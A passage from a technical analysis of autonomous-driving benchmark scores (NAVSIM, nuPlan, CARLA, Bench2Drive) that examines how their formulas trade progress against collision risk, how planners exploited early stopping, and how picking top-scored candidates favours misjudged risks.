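nuPlan's cap is less protective, because its human drivers often broke the speed limit. On a test set of 1,118 scenarios, a replay of their driving scored 99 on progress and 97 on speed-limit compliance. PDM-Hybrid, a version of PDM-Closed with a learned long-range correction, scored 100 on speed-limit compliance but only 90 to 92 on progress. At nuPlan's weights, matching the humans on both terms would raise the score by 1.4 to 2.1 points if nothing else changed. Dauner and colleagues themselves point out that a planner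 can hardly reach full progress while obeying the limit.

### The break-even risk

A plan that passes the time-to-collision and comfort checks with an EP of 0.8 has a PDMS of (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. A riskier plan that raises EP to 0.9 scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.958 if it passes the gates. If it fails one with probability *p*, its expected score is 0.958 × (1 − *p*), which equals 0.917 when *p* is 4.3 per cent. If the safer plan is certain to pass the gates, a planner that maximises expected score will therefore choose the riskier plan whenever *p* is below 4.3 per cent.

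In general, when the other weighted terms pass, the break-even risk is

*p* = 5 × (gain in EP) / (5 × new EP + the other weights)

The weights on terms other than progress add up to 7 in PDMS and 11 in both EPDMS and the nuPlan score. Under EPDMS, the same increase in progress from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.938 to 0.969, and the break-even risk falls to 3.2 per cent. In scenes where extended comfort is missing and its weight drops out, the break-even risk is 3.7 per cent.

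| Change in EP | PDMS | EPDMS | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 0 to 1 | 41.7% | 31.3% | 100% |

The last nuPlan figure is 100 per cent because a car that stays put fails the making-progress gate and scores zero. If the human covered 20 metres, a plan that covers less than 4 metres scores zero, so a plan that covers more has a higher expected score, however risky it is, unless it is certain to fail a gate.

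A risk of 4.3 per cent means one failure in 23 plans. If the reference distance is 40 metres, the bolder plan gains 4 metres and covers 36, which works out to one failure per 92 seconds, or about 830 metres, of driving. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, about a million times that distance. The comparison exaggerates the problem because NAVSIM's designers selected difficult scenes and because a gate failure can be as minor as one corner of the car crossing the road edge, but neither reason comes close to explaining so large a difference.

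The break-even risk is also large compared with planners' actual failure rates. PDM-Hybrid had at-fault collisions in about 2 per cent of its 15-second test scenarios, and Dauner and colleagues blame some of these on objects that appear suddenly in the recordings. A gain of 0.1 in progress would justify adding 3.2 percentage points to a small risk, which would more than double PDM-Hybrid's collision rate.

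The penalty for hitting an object such as a traffic cone is even smaller. It halves the score, so under PDMS, raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets an 8.7 per cent chance of such a collision.

Time to collision and progress (EP) both have a weight of 5, so a gain of 0.1 in EP offsets a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of failing the time-to-collision check, if the gates and comfort are unaffected. A stationary plan with no progress that passes the check scores 7/12, the same as a full-progress plan that fails it.

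In the left-turn scene, suppose that PDM-Closed would cover 15 metres. Waiting scores 0.583, and creeping forward 2 metres scores 0.639. An early turn that covers the full 15 metres scores 1 if it passes every check. If the predicted gap to the oncoming car is 1 second, the turn passes the time-to-collision check and has a higher expected score than waiting at any crash risk below 41.7 per cent. If the gap is 0.8 seconds, the turn fails the check and can at best tie with waiting, even with no crash risk.

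Averaging over scenes hides the difference between slow driving and occasional crashes. A planner that covers 68 per cent of the human's distance in every nuPlan scenario, with no other fault, scores 90. A planner that drives perfectly in nine scenarios and crashes in the tenth also scores 90. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of the benchmark with more realistic reactive traffic, adds a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero. The success rate would be 100 per cent for the slow planner and 90 per cent for the one that crashes.

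### Where risk costs nothing

The score often misses the danger that the break-even calculation assumes it registers. Gaps of 1 second and 10 seconds both pass the time-to-collision check, so narrowing the gap from 10 seconds to 1 does not lower the score. Yet a car at 54 km/h that is 1 second from a stopped vehicle has 15 metres left, and at a hard deceleration of 6 m/s² it needs nearly 19 metres to stop. If a NAVSIM plan ends at that moment, four seconds in, it has neither collided nor broken the threshold, so it can earn full marks even though braking at that rate can no longer prevent the crash.

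The at-fault rule also leaves some dangerous lane changes unpenalised. Suppose the planner's car completes a lane change just in front of a faster car. In the original NAVSIM, the faster car replays its recorded motion and drives into the back of the planner's car. The planner's car is not at fault, and the time-to-collision check disregards objects behind it, so the lane change doesn't lower the score and may gain distance.

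Cao and colleagues replaced the replayed vehicles with ones that follow IDM and respond to the planner's car, though pedestrians still replay their recorded motion. The car behind can now brake, which is more realistic, but it brakes by rule and is never distracted. A cut-in that depends on another driver reacting quickly may therefore end without a collision.

The *NAVSIM* paper acknowledges that its score gives little importance to what happens behind the car, and this may have affected its results. Latent TransFuser, a planner that uses only forward-facing cameras, scored 83.8, while UniAD and PARA-Drive, which use cameras all round the car, scored 83.4 and 84.0. The paper suggests the at-fault rule as one reason why the extra views made so little difference. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the planners also differ in other ways.

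PDMS has no term for red lights, stop signs or the speed limit. NAVSIM's software records driving on the wrong side of the road but does not count it towards PDMS. A plan that runs a red light without hitting anyone therefore keeps its full score, including the progress it gained by not stopping. EPDMS adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction, but it still has no speed-limit term.

EPDMS also does not penalise a planner for a violation that the human driver committed in the recorded scene. For example, if the human passed within 0.9 seconds of an oncoming car, a plan that does so is not penalised, even if it comes much closer. Published scores are not all comparable because this filter was later corrected, and *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results computed before and after the correction.

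### The designers' reasons

Motional, the company behind nuPlan, had not settled on a scoring formula when it first proposed the benchmark. *NuPlan* (2021) listed a weighted sum, a weighted sum of violations beyond set thresholds, and a hierarchy of metrics as options, and invited other researchers to help choose. Under a strict hierarchy with safety on top, no gain in progress could offset added collision risk, so a parked car would rank above a moving one whenever moving added the slightest risk. Multiplying gates by a weighted average is a compromise that rules out plans with a known crash but still ranks the others.

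Cao and colleagues favour multiplication because most components are either 0 or 1 and because it lets one serious failure pull down the whole result. They also found that the product of their benchmark's two stage scores tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than the average did.

On difficult scenes, the gates can outweigh progress. In a March 2026 snapshot of Cao and colleagues' leaderboard, the planner LTFv6 scored 84.4 and 89.5 on progress in the two stages, while ZTRS scored 66.6 and 63.5. ZTRS still had the higher overall score, 48.1 to 31.9, largely because it left the road and collided less often. A planner that fails gates in a fifth of its scenes can gain far more by avoiding those failures than by driving faster.

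Progress matters more once planners rarely fail a gate. PDM-Closed led the same leaderboard with 56.6, just ahead of DrivoR with 54.5. It scored 100 on progress, as expected, since it supplies the reference distance, while DrivoR scored about 75. In the first stage, that difference was worth 7.7 points of the weighted average, more than offsetting the 1.6 points PDM-Closed lost to DrivoR on time to collision and the 5.5 it lost on comfort. PDM-Closed also has an advantage in its inputs, because it reads true positions and a detailed map while DrivoR works from sensor data. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding the scoring than for judging which planner drives better.

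Most of the gaps in these scores have practical explanations. Karnchanachari and colleagues based nuPlan's thresholds on legal requirements and natural human driving. Only at-fault collisions count because replayed cars cannot react to the planner's car, so counting every contact would penalise planners for collisions that a real driver in the other car would prevent. Dauner and colleagues left traffic lights out of PDMS because label errors made human drivers appear to run red lights. They also omitted driving direction and the speed limit because early versions of those checks had technical problems or made little difference. The human filter avoids penalising a car that briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, though Cao and colleagues accept that it may also excuse bad driving.

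These are good reasons for a benchmark that compares planners built for other purposes, but weaker ones for a score that planners maximise. A threshold copied from human driving marks the limit of what careful people do, and they seldom drive at that limit on purpose. A planner that gains progress by moving closer to the limit has a reason to drive right at it.

The weights have the least support. The *NAVSIM* paper took them from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition, and reports that the top three entries in its own competition kept their places when all three weighted terms counted equally. This is little evidence that the weights balance progress against risk correctly. Even with equal weights, raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 would make up for a 3.4 per cent chance of failing a gate.

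The main evidence for the scores as a whole is that they agree with closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between nuPlan's closed-loop score and a reduced EPDMS without the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort terms. This is useful evidence that a short test can stand in for a longer simulation. But both scores give progress and time to collision a weight of 5 each, and they use nearly the same thresholds and at-fault rule, so their agreement cannot show that either penalises crashes by a sensible amount. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how a real vehicle would perform on the road.

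## How the CARLA driving score treats slow driving, collisions and early stopping

CARLA's driving score covers a whole route, so waiting at a left turn doesn't lower it as long as the car keeps up a reasonable average speed and reaches its destination in time. In NAVSIM, which scores four seconds of driving, a car that waits at the same turn can lose progress even if it could have turned safely a moment later. A crash also lowers the score less in CARLA than in NAVSIM, because the car keeps part of its score and can drive on.

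### The formula

CARLA hosts a public competition called the Leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the score for one route as

driving score = percentage of the route completed × the penalty factor for each infraction

A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. If it hits two vehicles, it scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The overall score is the average over all routes.

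| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Exceeding four minutes in a scenario that blocks the car | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |
| Driving slower than nearby traffic | As low as 0.70, applied at each quarter of the route |

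The collision factors are the same at any impact speed. The car earns no credit for distance driven off the road. The simulator ends the route if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 seconds. If this happens, the car keeps its score for the part it completed.

### Slow driving

The first version of the Leaderboard had no penalty for low speed. *SimLingo* (2025) reports that most planners drove very slowly as a result, because a slow car can react to other road users more easily. Version 2.0 added a speed penalty. A car that incurs the full penalty at all four checks scores 100 × 0.7⁴ = 24, even if it hits nothing. A car that keeps pace with traffic scores 50 after hitting a pedestrian and 36 after hitting two vehicles, so the formula can rank a slow car that hits nothing below a faster one that causes either kind of collision.

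Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing one dangerous situation. Its driving score uses nearly the same formula but leaves out the penalty for slow driving, so a car that crawls to the end within the time limit can still score 100. Bench2Drive reports speed separately as Efficiency, which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic, averaged over 20 points along the route.

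Researchers don't always apply the same scoring rules, even on the same routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a Bench2Drive protocol from a stricter CARLA protocol that includes speed penalties and a tighter time limit. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol and 65.89 under the stricter one. *SafeDrive* (2026), which introduces a planner of the same name, describes the Bench2Drive score as including a factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. It is unclear whether the planner's published result includes that penalty.

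### When a crash beats a safe stop

A car that stops safely halfway along its route and never restarts scores 50. If it instead hits a vehicle and finishes the route, it scores 60. A planner that maximises the score should therefore keep driving even if it is certain to hit a vehicle.

The stakes change as the car gets closer to its destination. Suppose it has completed a fraction *x* of the route without any infractions, and finishing carries a probability *p* of one collision with penalty factor *f*. Finishing then has the same expected score as stopping when

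*p* = (1 − *x*) / (1 − *f*)

With 80 per cent of the route complete, the break-even risk is 50 per cent for hitting a vehicle and 40 per cent for hitting a pedestrian. With 90 per cent of the route complete, these fall to 25 and 20 per cent.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a common failure of TransFuser++, the team's planner, which imitates a rule-based expert. The planner set off when the light turned green and turned left into an oncoming car without reacting to it. It then returned to its lane and completed the route. If the collision was its only infraction, its driving score was 60, whereas PDMS would give the turn zero.

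TransFuser++ averaged 84.2 on Bench2Drive and drove 67.3 per cent of the routes perfectly, so the remaining routes averaged about 52 points. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts a route as failed if the car crashes or stops safely before the end. Attempting a risky turn instead of stopping therefore raises the expected success rate unless a crash is certain.

Most waits end, and a car that waits for one oncoming vehicle can usually finish with a full score. Crashing scores higher only when the alternative is not finishing, as when traffic leaves no gap or roadworks block the lane. But a planner can't always predict how long it will have to wait, and after three minutes without moving it gets no credit for the rest of the route.

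### When stopping early beats finishing

On long routes, a car can get a higher CARLA driving score by stopping early. Each extra kilometre adds the same number of points before penalties, but each vehicle collision removes 40 per cent of the points the car has accumulated. A collision therefore removes more points the further the car has driven.

Suppose a planner hits vehicles at random, at an average rate of *r* per route, and commits no other infractions. Over a fraction *x* of the route, the number of collisions *N* follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rx*. The average of 0.6^*N* under that distribution is exp(−*rx*) × exp(0.6*rx*), which simplifies to exp(−0.4*rx*). The expected score is therefore

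100 × *x* × exp(−0.4*rx*)

Let *x* be the fraction of the route driven and *r* the expected number of collisions per full route. The slope of the expected score has the same sign as 1 − 0.4*rx*, so the score peaks at *x* = 1/(0.4*r*). The planner does best by finishing the route if *r* is at most 2.5. At *r* = 5, it does best by stopping halfway, which gives an expected score of 18.4, compared with 13.5 for finishing. Past collisions don't affect this choice because they reduce both scores by the same proportion.

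Zimmerlin and colleagues made a similar calculation that covered most kinds of infraction. They combined the penalties into an average factor per kilometre, *I*, and approximated the driving score on a route of *L* kilometres as 100 × *x* × *I*^(*xL*). This peaks at *x* = −1/(*L* ln *I*). For a route of 10.3 km, stopping early pays whenever *I* is below 0.907, which corresponds to about one vehicle collision every 5 km. (That is about two collisions per route, not 2.5, because their approximation spreads infractions evenly along the route instead of letting them occur at random.)

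They estimated *I* at 0.43 for TransFuser++, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Since this was only an estimate, they made the car stop after 1.5 km in their competition entries. TransFuser++ came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge and second in the other.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested early stopping on 20 validation routes averaging 12.4 km. Stopping after about a kilometre raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, although route completion fell from 68.5 to 11.5 per cent. For a version trained without data from the validation town, the score rose from 1.08 to 3.73. The car drove no better in either case. This is a clear case of metric exploitation, and it is unusual because the planner raised its score by making less progress.

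None of the good entries on the Leaderboard completed more than 18.1 per cent of the test routes on average, and Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all of them stopped early, deliberately or in effect. Low completion alone is weak evidence of this, since cars also get stuck, but CARLA's organisers confirmed that participants had learned to end the simulation partway instead of trying to finish.

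### The correction and what it leaves open

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed dividing the number of infractions by the distance driven before calculating the penalty. A car with a constant infraction rate would then have the same penalty factor at any distance, and its score would rise linearly with distance. In their tests, planners that stopped after a kilometre scored much lower under this formula than under the original.

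CARLA fixed the problem differently. Version 2.1, which the organisers introduced in March 2025 and which is still current, keeps the total number of infractions but no longer multiplies their penalties together. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the formula as

driving score = percentage of the route completed / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients)

The coefficient is 1.0 for each pedestrian collision, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Slow driving adds up to 0.4 at each quarter of the route. A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount as in version 2.0, so a car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route now scores 58.8 instead of 60. Repeated infractions lower the score less than they did in version 2.0, so five vehicle collisions now leave a score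 of 22 instead of 8.

The table shows expected scores for planners whose only infractions are random vehicle collisions.

| Collisions per full route | 2.0, stop halfway | 2.0, finish | 2.1, stop halfway | 2.1, finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 67.0 | 41.1 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

Under version 2.1, finishing the route has a higher expected score than stopping at any fixed distance, whatever the collision rate. A planner that keeps track of its own collisions could still gain a little by stopping early on some drives. If it averages five collisions per route but reaches halfway without one, it scores 50 by stopping there and 43.6 on average by finishing. Only about 8 per cent of its drives would reach halfway without a collision, so stopping on those drives would add roughly half a point to its average score.

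Even with the loophole fixed, the score is not a good guide to acceptable risk. In the last row of the table, a planner gains less than a point over stopping halfway by driving the rest of the route and hitting about five more vehicles. A competition has reason to encourage this, because it tests how well planners handle full routes and no real person gets hurt, but a car on a real road should stop if it crashes that often. Version 2.1 also still gives a lower score for driving slowly and harmlessly than for hitting a pedestrian. The full speed penalty at every quarter of the route leaves 38.5 points, while the pedestrian collision leaves 50.

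Bench2Drive still multiplies its penalties, but *SimLingo* points out that stopping early does not improve the score on such short routes. A planner would need to hit more than 2.5 vehicles in 150 metres for stopping early to help, by the calculation above. The score still favours finishing the route even when that means a crash.

### Does progress predict good driving?

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for rewarding progress. They collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and used rank correlation to test how well each NAVSIM component predicted the planners' ranking by driving score. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ego progress (EP) had the highest correlation of any component, at 0.83, followed by drivable area at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and the collision component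 at 0.45. PDMS as a whole reached 0.90.

| Planner | Collision component | Drivable area | EP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
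| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

SafeDrive had the best results on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but came only fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Driving slightly slowly for four seconds lowers the NAVSIM score only a little, but over a route, slow driving could make a car miss a green light, fall behind traffic and eventually run out of time. They also argue that a car that keeps well away from everyone may never find a gap when the other cars react to it.

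*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) supports the view that too little progress is a failure. Across eight models on Bench2Drive, it found a correlation of 0.85 between driving score and Efficiency, even though Efficiency is not part of the score. Models that stalled or crawled left routes incomplete, and the simulator ended some of their drives because the car had been stuck for too long. Good driving scores did not clearly require harsh driving. The correlation between comfort and driving score was −0.73 with Bench2Drive's usual comfort measure but −0.42 with a corrected one, which could easily be chance with eight models.

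A score based only on collisions would not penalise a planner for failing to complete the left turn, which is part of its task. But the driving score correlates with EP partly because of how it is calculated. It multiplies by the percentage of the route completed, so a planner that tends to keep moving has an advantage before collisions are counted. Comparing EP with collisions per kilometre would give more information about safety.

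The sample is also too small to establish that progress predicts success better than collision avoidance. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.3 to 0.97 for EP and from −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision component. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, a narrow range that makes any correlation hard to detect, while their EP ranges from 78.7 to 91.3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect. They also note that driving scores can vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, and that accurate speed planning might improve both EP and driving score without one causing the other.

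These correlations depend heavily on SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation across the remaining seven planners rises to 0.89 for EP and 0.67 for collisions, but drivable area (staying on the road) becomes the best predictor, at 0.93.

Excessive caution is also a doubtful explanation for SafeDrive's result, because SafeDrive ranked third of eight on EP, above VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both had higher driving scores. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, but the Bench2Drive protocol they say they used for this comparison omits those penalties. If SafeDrive's published score does include them, its developers tested it under a stricter rule. Adding the eight points that separate Hydra-NeXt's two results to SafeDrive's score would move it up to fourth. The chain of missed lights and delays also seems less likely on 150-metre routes, which take less than 20 seconds at 30 km/h.

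The slow planners on the first Leaderboard suggest that low speed makes collisions easier to avoid, at least in simulation, and none of these results shows that needless slowness causes crashes. Stopping in the wrong place can still be dangerous. In one of Zimmerlin and colleagues' examples, TransFuser++ hit a vehicle while turning through dense traffic, and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car. This is a single simulated case, and the first collision had more to do with misjudging a gap than with driving slowly.

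Wang and colleagues recommend adding a slow-driving penalty to NAVSIM. They also propose a simpler score, the product of the collision component, drivable area and EP, which matches PDMS's rank correlation of 0.90. It may work well for their intended purpose of comparing planners quickly, but as an optimisation target it would allow much more risk than PDMS. Raising EP from 0.8 to 0.9 would offset an 11.1 per cent risk of failing a gate, compared with 4.3 per cent under PDMS, because EP would no longer be averaged with time to collision and comfort.

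## Why picking the highest-scoring candidate favours misjudged risks

The break-even calculations assume that the planner has the true risk of each candidate trajectory. On the road, it has only its scorer's estimates, some of which are wrong. A planner that picks the highest-scoring candidate from a large pool tends to pick one whose score is too high. When the score rewards progress, that is often a fast trajectory whose risk the scorer underestimated.

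### How Hydra-MDP chooses a trajectory

Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM competition by choosing from a fixed list of trajectories, called a vocabulary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the vocabulary by sampling 700,000 four-second trajectories from nuPlan's recordings and grouping similar ones into clusters. The planner uses the same 4,096 or 8,192 cluster centres in every scene.

The planner's network learned from simulator labels for every entry in every training scene. It has a separate output for each score component, and another for how closely the entry matches what the human driver did. A version that learned to predict PDMS as a single number scored 80.2 instead of 83.0.

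While driving, Hydra-MDP combines the predictions and picks the entry with the highest total:

*total* = *w*₁ log(imitation) + *w*₂ log(NC) + *w*₃ log(DAC) + *w*₄ log(5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)

With *w*₁ at 0 and the other weights at 1, this ranks candidates exactly as PDMS would. Li, Wang and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and kept the best, to compensate for the network's uneven accuracy across components. The best values were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for *w*₁, 0.1 to 1 for *w*₂ and *w*₃, and 1 to 10 for *w*₄. Changing the weights requires no retraining because they apply only when the planner chooses a trajectory.

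For any weights in those ranges, progress counts at least as much relative to the gates as it does in PDMS. With *w*₂ at 0.5 and *w*₄ at 5, for example, raising predicted EP from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets a predicted collision risk of 36 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent under PDMS. The same weights also increase the penalty for failing the time-to-collision check, which is in the same bracket as progress. The network's outputs are not reliable probabilities, so a predicted 36 per cent may correspond to a much smaller real risk.

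In testing, the tuned weights made Hydra-MDP safer. PDMS rose from 83.0 to 85.7, mainly because the share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 91.7 to 96.1 per cent. The collision component rose only slightly, from 97.9 to 98.1, and EP hardly changed because the network had no progress output at that stage. The safety gain probably came from the low weight on imitation, which meant that the choice of plan depended on predicted rule violations. Adding a progress output then raised EP from 77.8 to 78.7 without increasing collisions.

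DrivoR, another learned planner, uses PDMS's own weights on the first version of NAVSIM but retuned weights that favour the gates on the harder second version (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026, *Driving on Registers*). The retuned weights raise the predicted collision component to the power of 10 and drivable area to the power of 13. With them, the same gain in EP offsets a predicted collision risk of only 0.5 per cent. In one illustrative scene, the default weights gave faster and more aggressive trajectories than the retuned ones.

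### One mistake in a hundred candidates

Suppose the oncoming car in the left-turn scene is so close that every early turn would end in a crash. The planner's pool contains 100 early turns and the option of waiting.

Waiting is safe and again scores 0.583 under PDMS. The scorer correctly marks 98 per cent of the early turns as dangerous and gives them scores of nearly zero. If it wrongly marks even one of the others as safe, that turn gets full credit for progress and scores close to 1. The planner then chooses it over waiting and turns into the oncoming car.

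If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the scorer makes none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The planner therefore chooses a dangerous turn 87 per cent of the time, even though its scorer judges 98 per cent of them correctly. With 10 early turns in the pool the figure would be 18 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be almost 100.

Wrongly rejecting one safe trajectory does much less harm, because the planner can usually take another that is nearly identical. So even if the scorer's errors cancel out on average across the pool, they still bias the choice towards risky trajectories. The fast candidates win because the metric rewards progress. If distance earned nothing, a dangerous turn that the scorer had wrongly judged safe could at best tie with waiting.

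The effect is weaker when some fast candidates really are safe. Suppose the pool also contains five safe early turns, the scorer passes all five, and the planner picks at random among the early turns that pass. It then picks a dangerous one about a quarter of the time. Ang, Yang and Wang (2026) note in *Adaptive-WAM* that planning scores often tie like this near the maximum, so they use their scorer mainly to check whether a plan is good enough, and less to rank plans.

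### When the mistakes come together

A real scorer's mistakes are not independent, because the 100 early turns are similar and the scorer evaluates them all from the same camera images. If glare hides the oncoming car, the scorer may rate every one of those turns as safe.

If the scorer passes or rejects all 100 together, the chance of a dangerous choice falls from 87 per cent to 2 per cent. If the turns fall into ten groups of near-duplicates, and the scorer passes or rejects each group as a whole but makes independent mistakes between groups, the chance is 18 per cent. The scorer wrongly passes an average of two candidates per scene in all three cases, but correlated errors concentrate those mistakes in fewer scenes.

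Correlated errors are harder to fix, however. Suppose a second scorer also wrongly passes 2 per cent of unsafe candidates, and the planner accepts only candidates that both scorers pass. If all the mistakes are independent, the chance of a dangerous turn drops from 87 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the second scorer wrongly passes the same candidates as the first, the chance stays at 87 per cent.

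The extreme case is a hazard that no component measures, because the scorer then penalises none of the candidates for running into it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Hydra-MDP++* that their planner broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre and swung back and forth between consecutive plans. NAVSIM's original components didn't fully cover these faults, so the team added outputs for traffic lights and lane keeping. They also defined a measure of consistency between plans, but the network does not predict it.

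In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the selection effect in six planners. They took each planner's 64 best candidates, added 960 variations, and simulated all of them to find their true scores. The extra candidates raised the best available PDMS by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the PDMS of the candidate that a single scorer picked fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points for every planner.

Besides the size of the pool, the way it was built contributed to the drop. Rao and colleagues generated 576 of the 960 variations by adjusting candidates towards what the scorer rated highly, so the scorer was especially likely to overrate them. The drop was in PDMS as a whole, so it is unclear how much of it came from fast, dangerous plans.

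Adding a second scorer recovered most of the loss. When a new candidate had to beat the current plan on one scorer and at least match it on the other, the final choice was 1.5 to 2.3 points better than with a single scorer. The two scorers' errors were therefore partly different. But enlarging the pool beyond the original 64 candidates changed the joint choice's result by only −0.2 to +0.4 points.

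### What a perfect scorer would choose

*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a planner could do if its final choice were perfect. They ranked a fixed vocabulary of trajectories by predicted score, kept the top candidates, and used the simulator's true scores to pick the best of them.

| Candidates kept | Collision component | Drivable area | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
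| 1 (the scorer's own choice) | 99.0 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 89.6 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 256 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

With 256 candidates, perfect selection scores 3.9 points higher on PDMS than the human driver. The human does at least as well on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so the whole lead comes from progress, where perfect selection's EP is 9.6 points higher and adds 4.0 points to PDMS. PDMS therefore rewards more progress than these drivers chose to make.

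The study doesn't show that the extra progress is unsafe. The chosen trajectories passed the safety checks almost as often as the human drivers, who may have driven more gently than they needed to. But passing those checks is weak evidence of safety, since a plan can pass with a gap of just over 0.9 seconds.

Perfect selection also uses hindsight. The simulator scores each candidate using what every other car did next, which the human driver couldn't know when deciding. If the oncoming car happened to slow down, an early turn gets a full score, even if it was risky when the driver had to choose. With 256 candidates, perfect selection can often find a risky trajectory that turned out well.

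Some published results use the same hindsight. Kirby and colleagues point out that several teams score many trajectories against the recorded future and report the best one, which NAVSIM's protocol does not intend. Among the results they list, the planner AutoVLA scores 89.1 normally and 92.1 with this method. Its EP rises from 81.9 to 87.6 and its collision component from 98.4 to 99.1, but its time-to-collision score falls from 98.0 to 97.1. If both results come from the same model, the score's weights caused this small drop, because the selection made no errors.

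### Searching for a higher score

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, go further than ranking a fixed pool. Their method, TOAD, searches for new trajectories that a scorer rates highly, while the car is driving and without retraining anything. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples options and concentrates on the best:

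1. Convert the planner's chosen trajectory into a series of accelerations and turning rates.
2. Draw 64 random variations and work out the path each would produce, using a simple model of the car.
3. Score each path and subtract two penalties.
4. Keep the best eight, and use their average and spread to draw the next 64.

TOAD repeats steps 2 to 4 five times for most planners, and 100 times for those with large fixed vocabularies. It then returns either the final average trajectory or the planner's original choice, whichever scores higher.

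One penalty applies to acceleration, jerk and turning beyond the usual comfort limits. The other, the anchoring penalty, increases with the square of the distance from the original controls. Xu and colleagues added it because the scorer is more reliable near the planner's own proposals, and a search further from them could find trajectories that "the scorer rates highly but cannot truly judge". Removing the anchoring penalty lowered EPDMS by 4.5 points for DrivoR and 4.1 for another planner, iPad.

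TOAD raised the average score of all seven planners in the team's tests, and Rao and colleagues also found average gains for all six planners in their reproduction. The table shows how much each component changed on the first version of NAVSIM, with DrivoR's scorer guiding every search.

| Planner | Collision component | Drivable area | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +4.1 |
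| ZTRS | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| iPad | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| GTRS-A | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| RAP-DINO | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| DrivoR | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

ZTRS, the most cautious of the seven planners, made more progress but took more risk. Its PDMS rose by 2.1 points, but it did worse on all three safety components, and about 110 more of its plans left the road across the 12,146 test scenes. DiffusionDrive and iPad improved on every measure, so searching for a higher score does not necessarily make a planner less safe.

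On the harder second version of NAVSIM, the search mostly improved safety but reduced progress, with EP falling for five of the six planners tested. iPad's second-stage EP dropped from 85.4 to 78.4 while its collision component rose from 83.6 to 93.0, and its overall EPDMS rose from 34.7 to 49.8. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the search improving whichever component has the most room for improvement, as planners fail gates more often on these scenes. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, TOAD reduced DrivoR's collisions on all four sets of scenes but also lowered its route completion on three.

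### When the search outruns the scorer

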